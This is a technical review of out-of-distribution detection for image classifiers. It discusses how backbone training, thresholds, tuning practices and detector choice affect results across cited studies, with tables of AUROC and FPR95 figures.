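| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% | 13.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| Nearest neighbours, untuned DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

(The abstract gives 53% as the result for MNIST, but that is the average over all eight collections. The figure for MNIST alone is 38.2%.)

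On colon tissue, the energy detector wrongly flags 70.7% of reference images and the Mahalanobis detector 12.5%, although both use the same network. Much of the domain difference must therefore remain in the features. The energy detector misses it because the logits depend on the features only along the directions of the class weights. Whether information appears lost can depend on which layer a detector uses.

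The untuned DINOv2 does much better on other domains. Yang and colleagues use it to reject out-of-domain images before passing the rest to an ordinary detector, which lowers ReAct's error on colon tissue from 61.2% to 0.7%. They take this improvement as strong evidence for their theory. The improvement shows that DINOv2's features contain the difference between domains in an accessible form, but not that the ResNet's features lack it. A probe trained on the ResNet's features would have tested directly whether they do.

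### Teacher-guided training

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) make a weaker and more testable claim in a follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace*. They argue that training on one domain squeezes the features into the few directions that separate the classes. They measure this with the effective rank, which equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but on six of eight datasets the effective rank of its features was only 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of training classes.

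Their theorem about distance-based detectors assumes that both reference images and outliers have almost no feature energy outside those directions. In 38 of 40 dataset splits, however, the outliers had more energy there than the reference images did. So some of the signal remains in directions where reference images vary little. The Mahalanobis detector amplifies these directions and ordinary nearest-neighbour distance doesn't, which is consistent with the Mahalanobis detector's lower error rate on out-of-domain images (25.6% versus 35.0%).

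The proposed remedy changes the backbone's training. For each training image, a frozen DINOv2 model (the teacher) computes features, and the method removes the directions in which the teacher's class means differ. A small extra head on the ResNet then learns to predict the remainder from the ResNet's own features. The training loss adds this head's error to the usual classification loss:

L = L_classification + λ E[1 − cos(prediction, teacher's remainder)].

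The ResNet must therefore keep information that the labels alone don't require. After training, the teacher and the extra head are no longer needed. The method uses no outliers.

The table gives average FPR95 over the eight datasets, again as the share of reference images wrongly flagged.

| Detector on ResNet-50 | Out-of-domain, ordinary | Out-of-domain, guided | In-domain, ordinary | In-domain, guided |
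|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 52.7% | 41.7% | 73.9% | 67.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |

The features also spread out as intended. Their effective rank rose in 39 of 40 splits, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue. But the guided ResNet is still far behind the teacher on other domains, where the Mahalanobis detector flags only 1.1% of reference images when it uses the teacher's features.

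The best evidence that narrow training damages a backbone comes from DINOv2. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same small DINOv2 model on each dataset, the Mahalanobis detector's out-of-domain error rose from 1.1% to 22.3%, while its in-domain error fell from 81.2% to 68.3%. Fine-tuning therefore made new domains harder to detect but new classes easier. Teacher guidance lowered the out-of-domain error only to 21.5%. The team suggests that guidance adds little when the teacher and student start from the same weights. That explanation is incomplete, because a student whose features still matched the teacher's should detect other domains as well as the teacher does.

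### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detecting outliers with a classifier trained on reference classes is flawed as an approach. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training, and logit-based detectors measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to give. Neither is the same as determining whether the input comes from a different distribution.

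In one demonstration, a ResNet-18 was trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and was then tested with dogs as outliers. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537. The training task had never required features that distinguish dogs from cats. Logit-based detectors can also reject normal images. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier's predictions for them should be uncertain, and detectors could barely separate these photographs from outliers (AUROC about 0.6).

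Li and colleagues used a linear probe, which they call an oracle, to divide detection errors into two parts. They call the probe's own shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible and attribute it to indistinguishable features. Better use of the features could remove the rest of the error. For four classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required the outliers, and the directions that improved detection on one outlier set made it worse on others.

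A linear probe's results cannot justify the word "irreducible". If the outliers form a tight cluster in the middle of a shell of reference features, no linear classifier separates them well, but distance from the centre separates them perfectly. The probe also uses only one layer. For both reasons, its AUROC is a lower bound on the AUROC achievable from the network's features.

There is independent evidence that detectors often miss information that a probe can find. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, recorded how a network's output changes when parts of its attention mechanism are switched off. In 19 settings, a linear probe used these measurements to detect outliers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to reference data matched it. For example, when the outliers were posts from an unseen newsgroup about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between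 0.51 and 0.60 and the probe scored 0.882, so the detectors' near-chance scores did not mean that the information was lost.

The same study found another possible cause in a set of scanned documents, where one detector had an AUROC of 0.326 for office memos while a probe scored 1.000. The memos were supposed to be outliers, but the classifier had trained on them and the detector's reference data still included them. After Balachandran removed them from the training and reference data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC was 0.911.

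Li and colleagues extend their criticism to models of the reference density. Suppose the reference is N(0, 1) and the outliers come from N(2, 1). Flagging inputs with a low density under the exact reference model gives an AUROC of 0.855, whereas treating larger values as more outlying gives 0.921. An accurate model of the reference therefore isn't the best detector for these outliers. However, this is the usual trade-off between one-sided and two-sided rules. If the outliers come from N(−2, 1) instead, the one-sided rule's AUROC drops to 0.079, while the density rule's stays at 0.855.

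### The reply from broadly pretrained backbones

The argument about dogs and cats holds only if the network was trained on just the reference classes. A backbone trained on much broader data may have learned the missing difference for other reasons. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested this in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, using 59 pairs of backbone and task in vision and language. They froze each backbone and fitted detectors to unlabelled reference data.

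One detector was a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean and covariance for all the reference features. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and applies SCOPED's ratio to that model's score field. With CIFAR-100 as the reference and CIFAR-10 as near outliers, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.943 on the large DINOv3 model, close to results from fine-tuned networks. All images were shrunk to the same size before being enlarged, which rules out the resizing artefact that inflated some earlier results. As the backbones improved, both detectors did better and the gap between them almost disappeared. This suggests that quite different detectors can pick up the relevant differences when the backbone is strong.

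Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found something similar with ImageNet-1K as the reference. A nearest-neighbour detector on an untuned DINOv2 had an average FPR95 of 29.3% over four outlier sets, against 54.2% for SigCLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Here a source that differs from the reference was an advantage, and fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K removed some of it, making detection worse on three of the four sets.

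Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining helps but consider it insufficient. They tested a giant DINOv2 model on ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images that show none of the ImageNet-1K classes. Their probe still had more than 5% error, and the best ordinary detector did worse. They also note that some pretrained networks do well on this set because their training data included ImageNet-21K. But familiarity with the outliers can't easily explain every success. With colon tissue as the reference, the untuned DINOv2 model wrongly flagged only 0.1% of reference images when detecting chest X-rays, and Yang and colleagues consider both kinds of image to be outside its training data.

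A broad backbone is much less reliable for fine distinctions within a narrow domain, as the 81.2% in-domain error shows. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of class information in DINOv2's features. Their training method casts doubt on that explanation, because it has to remove the directions in which the teacher's class means differ. The features may contain class information that is hard to find without labels.

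The "wrong questions" argument is convincing as a claim that detection cannot be guaranteed, because nobody can know from reference data alone how future outliers will differ. It is less convincing as a prediction that detectors will perform badly, since their performance depends heavily on what else the backbone has learned.

### The invisible gorilla effect

A detector can also be better at catching outliers that resemble what the classifier was trained to recognise. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, named this effect after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white overlooked a person in a black gorilla suit. They trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested whether detectors flagged photographs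 that contained them. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is closer to the reddish colour of lesions, than for black ink.

The study covers 40 detectors and seven benchmarks. On the skin photographs, most detectors were worse at detecting artefacts whose colour differed from that of the lesions. AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 for detectors based on the classifier's output or penultimate layer. To check that colour was responsible, the team digitally recoloured the charts while preserving their texture, and the pattern remained. Only one detector, which measured the reconstruction error of a diffusion model, showed no drop on any of the three skin benchmarks.

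In an experiment on chest X-rays, researchers trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright. The outliers were X-rays with a small square added at a random position. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 6.3 points lower for dark squares than for bright ones. The researchers then darkened the hearts in all the images and trained new classifiers. This time, the AUROC was 4.3 points lower for bright squares than for dark ones. Darkening the hearts also changed the reference data, so the change in what the classifier had to look for may not explain the whole reversal.

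These results contradict the common assumption that outliers become easier to detect as they look less like the reference data, but they don't show that the features lack information about the unusual colours. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in artefact colour tended to lie along directions in which the training features vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives such directions little weight. When they removed the five most colour-sensitive directions, the gap in detection performance between similar and dissimilar colours narrowed for several detectors. Removing directions can't add information, so wherever this made dissimilar artefacts easier to detect, the signal was already in the remaining features. Finding these directions required labelled artefacts, but removing the directions found with colour charts also helped with ink.

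## Thresholds and settings chosen on other data

Even when a backbone has kept the information that separates outliers from reference data, a detector needs a threshold and usually a few other settings. If these were chosen on data that differs from the inputs in use, a detector with a good AUROC can still fail.

### A threshold that no longer fits

Suppose detection scores on reference data follow a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of valid inputs. If outliers score 3 higher on average, with the same spread, the AUROC is 0.983 and the detector misses 9% of outliers at this threshold.

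If a new camera raises all the scores by 1, the AUROC is still 0.983, because it depends only on how the scores of outliers compare with those of valid inputs. But the old threshold now flags 26% of valid inputs. If 1% of inputs are outliers, false alarms per 1,000 inputs rise from about 50 to about 257, and correct alarms rise from about 9 to 10.

If the scores fall by 1 instead, the share of missed outliers rises from 9% to 36%. This failure is harder to notice because false alarms drop to 0.4%, which looks like an improvement.

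FPR95 doesn't reveal either problem because researchers normally compute its threshold from the reference images in the test itself. After either shift, they would set a new threshold and again find that the detector accepts 9% of outliers. Zhang and colleagues don't specify a threshold in their definition of a detector and call it "case-dependent".

Changing the backbone can shift the scores much more than changing the camera does. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a reference image from its class mean is, on average, about equal to the number of features, so a threshold set on a network with 768 features would flag nearly every image if it were reused on a network with 2,048.

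### Should a harmless change set off an alarm?

Whether those 26% are false alarms depends on what the user wants the detector to flag. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should accept changes that leave an image's class intact. A person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't treat a blurry photo of a dog as something new, and if the detector rejects such photos, the system gains nothing from a classifier that can recognise them. Their "full-spectrum" benchmark therefore adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the ImageNet classes to the set the detector should accept. For most detectors, this lowered the AUROC on near outliers by more than 10%.

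*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues the opposite, that a detector should flag a change of conditions because it can make a network's output unreliable. Figures from Zhang and colleagues lend this some support. Their ResNet-50 classifies 76.2% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 54.4% when the shifted images are included. A detector that rejects shifted images will therefore often reject images that the classifier would have misclassified.

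Detecting new classes and predicting the classifier's mistakes are different tasks, and a benchmark can't determine which one a user needs. That choice is part of defining the reference distribution. Accepting harmless changes as valid can mean missing more outliers. Suppose half of the valid inputs come from the new camera and score 1 higher, while outliers keep their old scores. The threshold then has to rise to 2.34 to flag 5% of valid inputs overall, which increases the share of missed outliers from 9% to 25%. At that threshold, the detector flags about 1% of valid inputs from the old camera and 9% from the new one.

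#### Results on shifted reference data

In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) applied the same harmless changes to reference images and outliers. They divided ImageNet's classes into a reference half and an outlier half, splitting closely related classes between the two. Dalmatians, for example, are in the reference half and Great Pyrenees dogs are outliers. They then tested nine detectors that use CLIP, first on ordinary photographs and then on corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of both halves.

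All nine detectors did worse on the shifted images, with AUROC falling by 0.037 to 0.073. The best, NegPrompt, fell from 0.810 to 0.751. The ranking of the detectors changed little (rank correlation 0.90), so a detector that did well on ordinary photographs was still a reasonable choice.

That didn't hold for two tests on images from practical applications. On photographs from wildlife cameras, where the harmless change is a new camera location, AUROCs ranged from 0.576 to 0.787, and NegPrompt came last. On satellite images taken in different years, no detector's AUROC exceeded 0.564. There are no matching results on images without these shifts, so the tests don't isolate the effect of location or year. CLIP classifiers adapted to the wildlife photographs were about as accurate at new locations as at familiar ones, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from telling the species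 apart.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares detectors that reshape a classifier's activations on full-spectrum versions of ImageNet-200 and ImageNet. ASH-S, which sets small activations to zero and rescales the rest, performed best. The paper's own detector performed about as well as the others.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more severe change by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at high strength to both reference images and outliers, much as bad weather would affect everything a camera sees. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five outlier sets.

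| Detector | Stores training statistics | ImageNet, clean → corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | No | 0.869 → 0.728 | 0.753 → 0.616 |
| Energy | No | 0.855 → 0.762 | 0.768 → 0.643 |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | 0.759 → 0.378 | 0.812 → 0.654 |
| ViM | Yes | 0.876 → 0.303 | 0.756 → 0.629 |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | 0.806 → 0.263 | 0.700 → 0.592 |

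On ImageNet, the three detectors that compare an image with stored training statistics fell far below chance, tending to rank corrupted outliers as more normal than corrupted reference images. AUROCs this low show that the features still separate the two groups but the stored statistics have become misleading.

On CIFAR-100, the same three detectors stayed above chance and lost about as much as the other two, possibly because the CIFAR-100 network was trained with AugMix, whose distorted copies may have prepared it for corrupted images. Stored statistics are therefore a risk when conditions change, but the size of that risk depends on the backbone.

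### Settings that depend on the backbone

The most useful layer for detection can change with the type of image corruption. With CIFAR-100 as the reference and LSUN as the outliers, Lee and colleagues found that Gaussian noise made the deep layers less useful, while defocus blur made the early layers less useful. Their detector, DART, averages scores over several layers. Single layers sometimes beat this average on one kind of corruption but failed badly on another.

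**Temperature** is a number by which some detectors divide the logits before applying the softmax. Changing it can reverse how a detector ranks two images. For example, if two images have logits (10, 8, 0) and (6, 3, 3), their largest probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.88 and 0.91, so the second image looks more normal. At temperature 10 they are 0.46 and 0.40, so the first image looks more normal. If another backbone produced the same logits multiplied by ten, it would need temperature 10 to give the same ranking as the first backbone at temperature 1.

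Changing the noise level in a diffusion detector can also reverse a ranking, as it did for SCOPED on a single face model. A step number can be reused with another model family only after matching the noise levels.

**Clipping percentile.** Setting ReAct's ceiling as a percentile adjusts it to the size of the new backbone's activations, but doesn't help on a sparse backbone like the one in the four-feature example.

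A constant that combines two quantities can also depend on the backbone's scale. The MahaVar detector takes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class and subtracts α times the variance of the squared distances to all classes:

d_min − α Var(d).

If another backbone's features are twice as far apart in these units, the squared distances are four times as large and their variance is sixteen times as large. To keep the same ranking, α must then be divided by four.

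*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* found a roughly tenfold difference in the best value of α between two ResNet-50 networks trained with different recipes (0.0761 and 0.0073). The team made α unitless using the average distance and average variance on each backbone's training data. With the published value converted this way, the detector beat Mahalanobis++ on all 11 ImageNet backbones, with an average AUROC of 0.890 against 0.873. The conversion corrects only for scale. On five backbones examined more closely, the best converted value was roughly 2 to 3 for four but about 12 for the newer ResNet-50.

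### What tuning on outliers measures

The usual way to choose such settings is to try several values on outliers and keep the best. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for tuning on the test outliers. Their benchmark supplies validation outliers whose classes don't appear in the test, with 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR references and 1,763 from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet ones. However, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that tuning the same detectors on different outlier sets could change which detector performed best.

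*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* examines a subtler problem, which arises when a researcher tunes a detector on half of the images in an outlier dataset and tests it on the other half. This test shows whether the detector has memorised individual images, but not whether it has learned to recognise that particular dataset.

The team therefore compared two ways of fitting a detector:

- fit it on half of an outlier dataset and test it on the other half;
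- fit it on the other outlier datasets in the benchmark and test it on exactly the same images as before.

Both fits also use the same reference images. The *inflation* is the drop in AUROC from the same-dataset fit to the held-out fit, averaged over the outlier datasets.

The experiments cover 11 public ImageNet classifiers, from ResNet-18 to several vision transformers, with five outlier datasets. They also cover six CIFAR-100 architectures, each trained three times with the same recipe, with six outlier datasets.

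The simplest detector, VarRatio, uses the same two quantities as MahaVar but combines them as log d_min − log Var(d), which removes α and leaves nothing to tune. The larger fits use either all the features or 13 summary numbers per image, such as the distance to the nearest class and the gap between the top two logits. Each pair of AUROCs in the table gives the same-dataset result first, then the held-out result.

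| What the team fitted | Fitted parameters | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0 | 0.891 → 0.891 | 0.808 → 0.808 |
| MahaVar's α | 1 | 0.899 → 0.894 | 0.823 → 0.808 |
| Linear rule on 13 summary numbers | 13 | 0.921 → 0.902 | 0.852 → 0.804 |
| Small network on 13 summary numbers | 140,000 | 0.934 → 0.898 | 0.876 → 0.798 |
| Linear rule on all features | about 1,000 | 0.989 → 0.917 | 0.945 → 0.747 |
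| Network on all features | 660,000 | 0.991 → 0.914 | 0.942 → 0.745 |

Inflation grows from 0.005 to 0.077 on ImageNet, and from 0.015 to about 0.20 on CIFAR-100. The larger fits still bring a small real gain on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the linear rule on all features looks far better than VarRatio when the outlier dataset is familiar, but is clearly worse when it's new. The difference between familiar and new outlier datasets is even larger at a fixed threshold. At the threshold that accepts 95% of reference images, this rule accepts 5% of outliers from the familiar dataset and 35% from a new one on ImageNet, and 26% and 80% on CIFAR-100.

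#### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

The inflation in the table seems to depend more on the choice of input than on the number of fitted parameters, so ordinary overfitting probably doesn't explain it. When the team kept the 13 summary numbers as the input and increased the number of fitted parameters from 13 to 540,000, inflation on ImageNet rose only from 0.019 to 0.036. When they kept 13 parameters but replaced the summary numbers with 13 random directions in feature space, inflation was 0.109.

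It matters more whether the fitted rule can use information about which class an image resembles. Suppose one outlier dataset contains close-ups of fabric, which lie near the ImageNet class "velvet". A rule that can use the distance to "velvet" may learn to flag images near that class as outliers. This works on fabric but is useless on photographs of plants.

The team isolated this effect by sorting each image's class distances by size, which keeps the values but hides which class each belongs to. On ImageNet, a linear rule's inflation was 0.031 with sorted distances and 0.083 with unsorted ones. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.068 and 0.168. Inflation was higher with unsorted distances on all 17 backbones.

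For a linear rule there is also a formula. Let Δ be the displacement of an outlier dataset's mean from the reference mean, measured in Mahalanobis units, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other outlier datasets. A rule fitted to the dataset itself separates its mean from the reference mean by ‖Δ‖ standard deviations. A rule fitted to the other datasets manages only ‖Δ‖ cos θ, so the loss is

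‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ).

With ‖Δ‖ = 2 and an angle of 60 degrees, the separation falls from 2 to 1 and the AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.760. The average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide class identity and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. Across 274 combinations of input and ImageNet backbone, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation.

With unsorted distances on ImageNet, inflation fell from 0.137 when the held-out rule was fitted on one other outlier dataset to 0.083 when it was fitted on four. Inflation was still falling with four datasets, so a larger and more varied collection might reduce it further.

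#### Tuning one constant on validation outliers

The team also tuned α on the benchmark's validation outliers, as most researchers would. The average AUROC was 0.894 on ImageNet and 0.807 on CIFAR-100, the same as when they tuned α on the other outlier datasets. Since this practice inflated AUROC by almost nothing, they conclude that it is sound for tuning a single constant.

The absence of inflation doesn't mean that tuning helped much, since VarRatio reaches 0.891 and 0.808 without any. The validation outliers are also not fully separate from the test data, because OpenImage-O and Tiny ImageNet each supply one of the test datasets. α is the only constant tested this way, so the result may not extend to ReAct's ceiling or the number of neighbours.

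### Choosing settings from reference data alone

Mondal and colleagues avoid outlier datasets by treating some of the reference classes as outliers. They train a new copy of the network on the remaining classes and tune the detector to separate the left-out classes from them. They repeat this with different random choices of classes, look for the settings that work best on average, and apply those settings to the original network.

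They compared held-out classes with two stand-ins that are easier to produce, images of random noise and reference images with small adversarial changes. Random noise can be a very poor guide. When they used it to choose the number of neighbours for a nearest-neighbour detector on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the detector's AUROC on iNaturalist was 0.638, compared with 0.860 when they used held-out classes.

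The comparison with real validation outliers is a harder test. The average AUROCs below are for the same ResNet-50, and each pair lists the result of tuning on validation outliers first and the result of tuning on held-out classes second. VRA and PLF reshape the activations, as ReAct does, but have more settings.

| Detector | Settings | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 0.774 → 0.774 | 0.937 → 0.926 |
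| ASH | 1 | 0.782 → 0.782 | 0.957 → 0.953 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 0.711 → 0.715 | 0.902 → 0.899 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.778 → 0.753 | 0.949 → 0.919 |
| PLF | 7 | 0.768 → 0.781 | 0.953 → 0.919 |

When a detector has only one setting to choose, held-out classes work almost as well as real outliers. With more settings, they do about 0.03 worse on far outliers. This makes sense because held-out classes come from the same collection as the reference data and so resemble near outliers. The real outliers used for validation come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far test sets. Some of their advantage for VRA and PLF may therefore come from the shared dataset, but nobody has measured how much, if at all, this inflates the two detectors' results.

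*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* tested the same idea on CIFAR-100, with less favourable results. Choosing α on held-out classes gave worse results than untuned VarRatio, and the chosen value varied about tenfold depending on which classes were held out.

Retraining is another obstacle. For ImageNet-1K, Mondal and colleagues used six numbers of missing classes with five random choices each, which means training 30 extra networks. Someone who downloads a large backbone usually can't retrain it even once. But retraining may be unnecessary if the backbone never trained on the reference data. For example, with a diffusion model trained on faces and CIFAR-10 as the reference, one could leave the frogs out when fitting the reference statistics and use them as stand-in outliers.

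Other rules, such as GEPC's preference for noise levels at which its statistic is stable, use no stand-ins. But a stable statistic isn't necessarily useful, since one that has the same value for every image is perfectly stable and has an AUROC of 0.5. Reference data can show how valid inputs score, but not how unknown outliers will score. The gorilla study found that even an artefact's colour can affect whether a detector flags it.

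Reference data can put a constant such as α on the right scale for a new backbone and correct a threshold that has drifted. In the camera example, fresh valid images from the new camera would move the threshold from 1.645 to 2.645 and bring false alarms back to 5%. But someone has to know that the images are valid. If 5% of an unlabelled sample from the original camera were outliers, setting the threshold at the sample's 95th percentile would raise it from 1.645 to about 2.26, and the share of outliers missed would grow from 9% to 23%.

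## Ways of moving a detector to a new backbone or dataset

A new threshold is enough only if the detector still ranks outliers above reference inputs. Otherwise, moving the detector requires changing its reference statistics, input features or output scores, or choosing a different detector. Researchers have proposed methods for each, which differ most in the data they need from the new backbone or dataset.

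### New reference statistics from about 100 images

DiffPath fits its reference density to a full training set, which is 50,000 images for CIFAR-10. In May 2026, *Geometry over Density* introduced UFCOD, a detector that needs only 80 to 150 unlabelled reference images. Its backbone is a frozen diffusion model trained on CelebA faces.

UFCOD adds noise to an image at ten levels, runs the network at each level, and reduces the ten noise predictions ε_t to two numbers:

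f₁ = Σ_t ‖ε_t‖² and f₂ = Σ_t ‖ε_{t+1} − ε_t‖².

Each reference image thus becomes a point f_i in a plane. The detection score of a new image at point f is a softened distance to the nearest reference point:

−T log Σ_i exp(−‖f − f_i‖/T), with T = 0.5.

When T is close to zero, only the nearest reference image counts. A larger T gives weight to more reference images, so a single odd one distorts the result less. Computing the two numbers takes about 0.1 seconds per image on one GPU, or roughly ten seconds for 100 reference images.

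On DiffPath's twelve pairings, UFCOD has an average AUROC of 0.937, against DiffPath's 0.931. All of this gain comes from the pairings with faces, since both detectors average 0.883 on the six without them. A small reference sample therefore seems to be enough for statistics this simple. The UFCOD paper's comparison with older detectors is less informative, because its versions of them are weak. Its version of MSMA averages 0.40 even with a model trained on each reference, whereas Heng and colleagues report 0.945 for it.

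UFCOD fails to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.547. For CIFAR-10 against Textures, the paper's text gives an AUROC of 0.954, but its results tables give 0.883, which is below DiffPath's 0.923. The two numbers UFCOD computes are both sums of squares, so it would probably also confuse photographs with their negatives, as DiffPath-1D does.

The paper predicts higher values of f₁ and f₂ for outliers, based on the usual intuition about unfamiliar images. An appendix states that this isn't guaranteed, and the paper's own measurements don't fit it. The average f₁ is highest for CelebA (5.62), the face dataset that the network trained on, followed by CIFAR-10 (4.21) and SVHN (3.87). GEPC's residuals had the same order. UFCOD can still work because, like kernel density recalibration, it is two-sided.

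The 100 images need to be typical of the reference. UFCOD picks them from a larger pool so that the images in the pool are, on average, close to one of the chosen images. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN as references, this gave an average AUROC of 0.878, only slightly higher than the 0.868 from random selection. Repeatedly adding the image farthest from those already chosen lowered the AUROC for SVHN from 0.944 to 0.804 because it filled the reference set with unusual house numbers. Deliberately including odd cases when collecting reference images by hand might cause the same problem.

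A sample this small also gives only a rough threshold. If you sort the detection scores of 100 fresh reference images and set the threshold at the 95th, the detector would flag between 2% and 11% of later reference images in 19 out of 20 such samples. To avoid setting a new threshold for each dataset, UFCOD rescales its scores with the mean and standard deviation of the reference sample. After rescaling, CIFAR-10's scores have a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.86, and SVHN's have −0.12 and 1.06. If both were normally distributed, a shared threshold of 1.645 would flag 3.4% of CIFAR-10 and 4.8% of SVHN. Those rates are close enough for many uses, but real scores may have longer tails than a normal distribution.

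### Choosing another detector

Refitting can't fix a detector that ranks images wrongly in the new domain. In August 2026, *SABRE* compared nine detectors on a frozen CLIP network, first on ordinary photographs and then on images of colorectal tissue. Five tissue types were the reference classes and three others were the outliers. The table gives AUROCs for four of the nine detectors. MCM uses CLIP's image-text matching to compare an image with the names of the reference classes.

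| Detector | Photographs (iNaturalist as outliers) | Colorectal tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.985 | 0.436 |
| MCM | 0.977 | 0.312 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.879 | 0.299 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.931 | 0.796 |

Choosing a detector by its performance on photographs would have given worse-than-chance results on tissue images. The two best detectors on photographs tend to score in-distribution tissue images as more out-of-distribution than the images they should flag.

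SABRE's remedy is to measure each detector's AUROC, A, on a small labelled sample from the new domain and give the detector the weight

w = max(0, 2A − 1).

SABRE gives a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 a weight of 0.6, and one at or below 0.5 a weight of zero. It puts the detectors on a common scale by replacing each score with the fraction of reference images in the sample that score lower, then takes the weighted average. Three language-model agents run the process. One chooses up to three detectors for each image, another summarises the results so far, and the third supplies the weights and records past mistakes.

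On the tissue images, the first agent alone, with equal weights, had an AUROC of 0.474. Adding the second agent raised it to 0.518, and adding the weights raised it to 0.763. The weights account for nearly all of the improvement, since choosing detectors at random with the same weights gave 0.766. Using all nine detectors gave 0.787 with the weights and 0.686 without them.

The best single detector reached 0.799. The paper argues that a user couldn't have identified it in advance, but they could have come close using the labelled sample that sets the weights. On validation images, the five detectors that measure distance from the reference features scored between 0.751 and 0.796, and the other four were all below 0.5. Even a small sample is enough to tell these groups apart, so using the detector with the best measured AUROC would probably have worked about as well as SABRE. The agents reduce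 the number of detectors per image from nine to 2.6, but most of these detectors do a little arithmetic on features CLIP has already computed, and running a language model several times per image could easily use more compute than it saves.

Labelling the sample of 150 images takes the most effort. Half of the images are outliers from the same three tissue types as the test outliers, so the results don't show how well the weights work for other kinds of outlier. The number of labels seems to matter less, since 50 gave an AUROC of 0.781 and 250 gave 0.757.

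SABRE also discards some information by giving inverted detectors zero weight. Reversing the largest softmax probability would turn its 0.299 into 0.701, but this would help only with outliers that fall on the same side of the reference images.

Weighting the detectors doesn't help if they all fail. On gastric tissue from another source, SABRE scored 0.514 and the best single detector scored 0.521. Changing the backbone can improve detection more than changing the detector. With BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and captions, the best single detector scored 0.936 on the colorectal images and SABRE scored 0.925.

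#### Choosing without labelled outliers

The collapse-based rule in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* needs no outliers from the new setting. But the study evaluates its shortlist of about eight detectors by the performance of the best one, and a user without outliers wouldn't know which one that is.

Some of the rule's advantage over a single fixed detector comes from its shortlist allowing eight attempts. On mid-distance outliers, the AUGRC gap to the best available detector is 3.56 when always using CTM, 1.38 with random shortlists of the same length, and 0.88 with the rule. The feature geometry therefore helps somewhat when the rule moves from VGG-13 to ResNet-18. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, however, random shortlists did about as well as the rule.

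*M3OOD* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses past results to choose a detector for a new dataset. The team ran nine detectors on a collection of video datasets with known outliers, then trained a regression model to predict each detector's performance from a description of the detector and the data. The data description combines features from a pretrained video network with simple measurements such as variance, colourfulness and the amount of motion. The method selects the detector with the highest predicted performance. In 12 tests, it outperformed the other selection methods the team tried.

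The method assumes that the new task resembles one in the collection. It also takes no measurements from the classifier that the detectors will use, so its recommendation would stay the same if that classifier were replaced. This is a serious limitation when the backbone changes, because a detector's performance can depend heavily on the training recipe, as ReAct's does.

### Fitting new features to an old detector

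*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the detector and adapts the features. The detector identifies adversarial examples (images altered to cause errors), which differ from ordinary outliers in that anyone with access to the classifier can generate as many as they like.

The detector takes features from four stages of the classifier and converts each into a list of 128 numbers. A small graph network compares the four lists and estimates the probability that the image is adversarial. When a new classifier replaces the old one, the graph network stays frozen. The method trains new conversion layers, along with a correction for each stage:

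corrected features = v_new + 0.1 tanh(R(v_new, v_old)).

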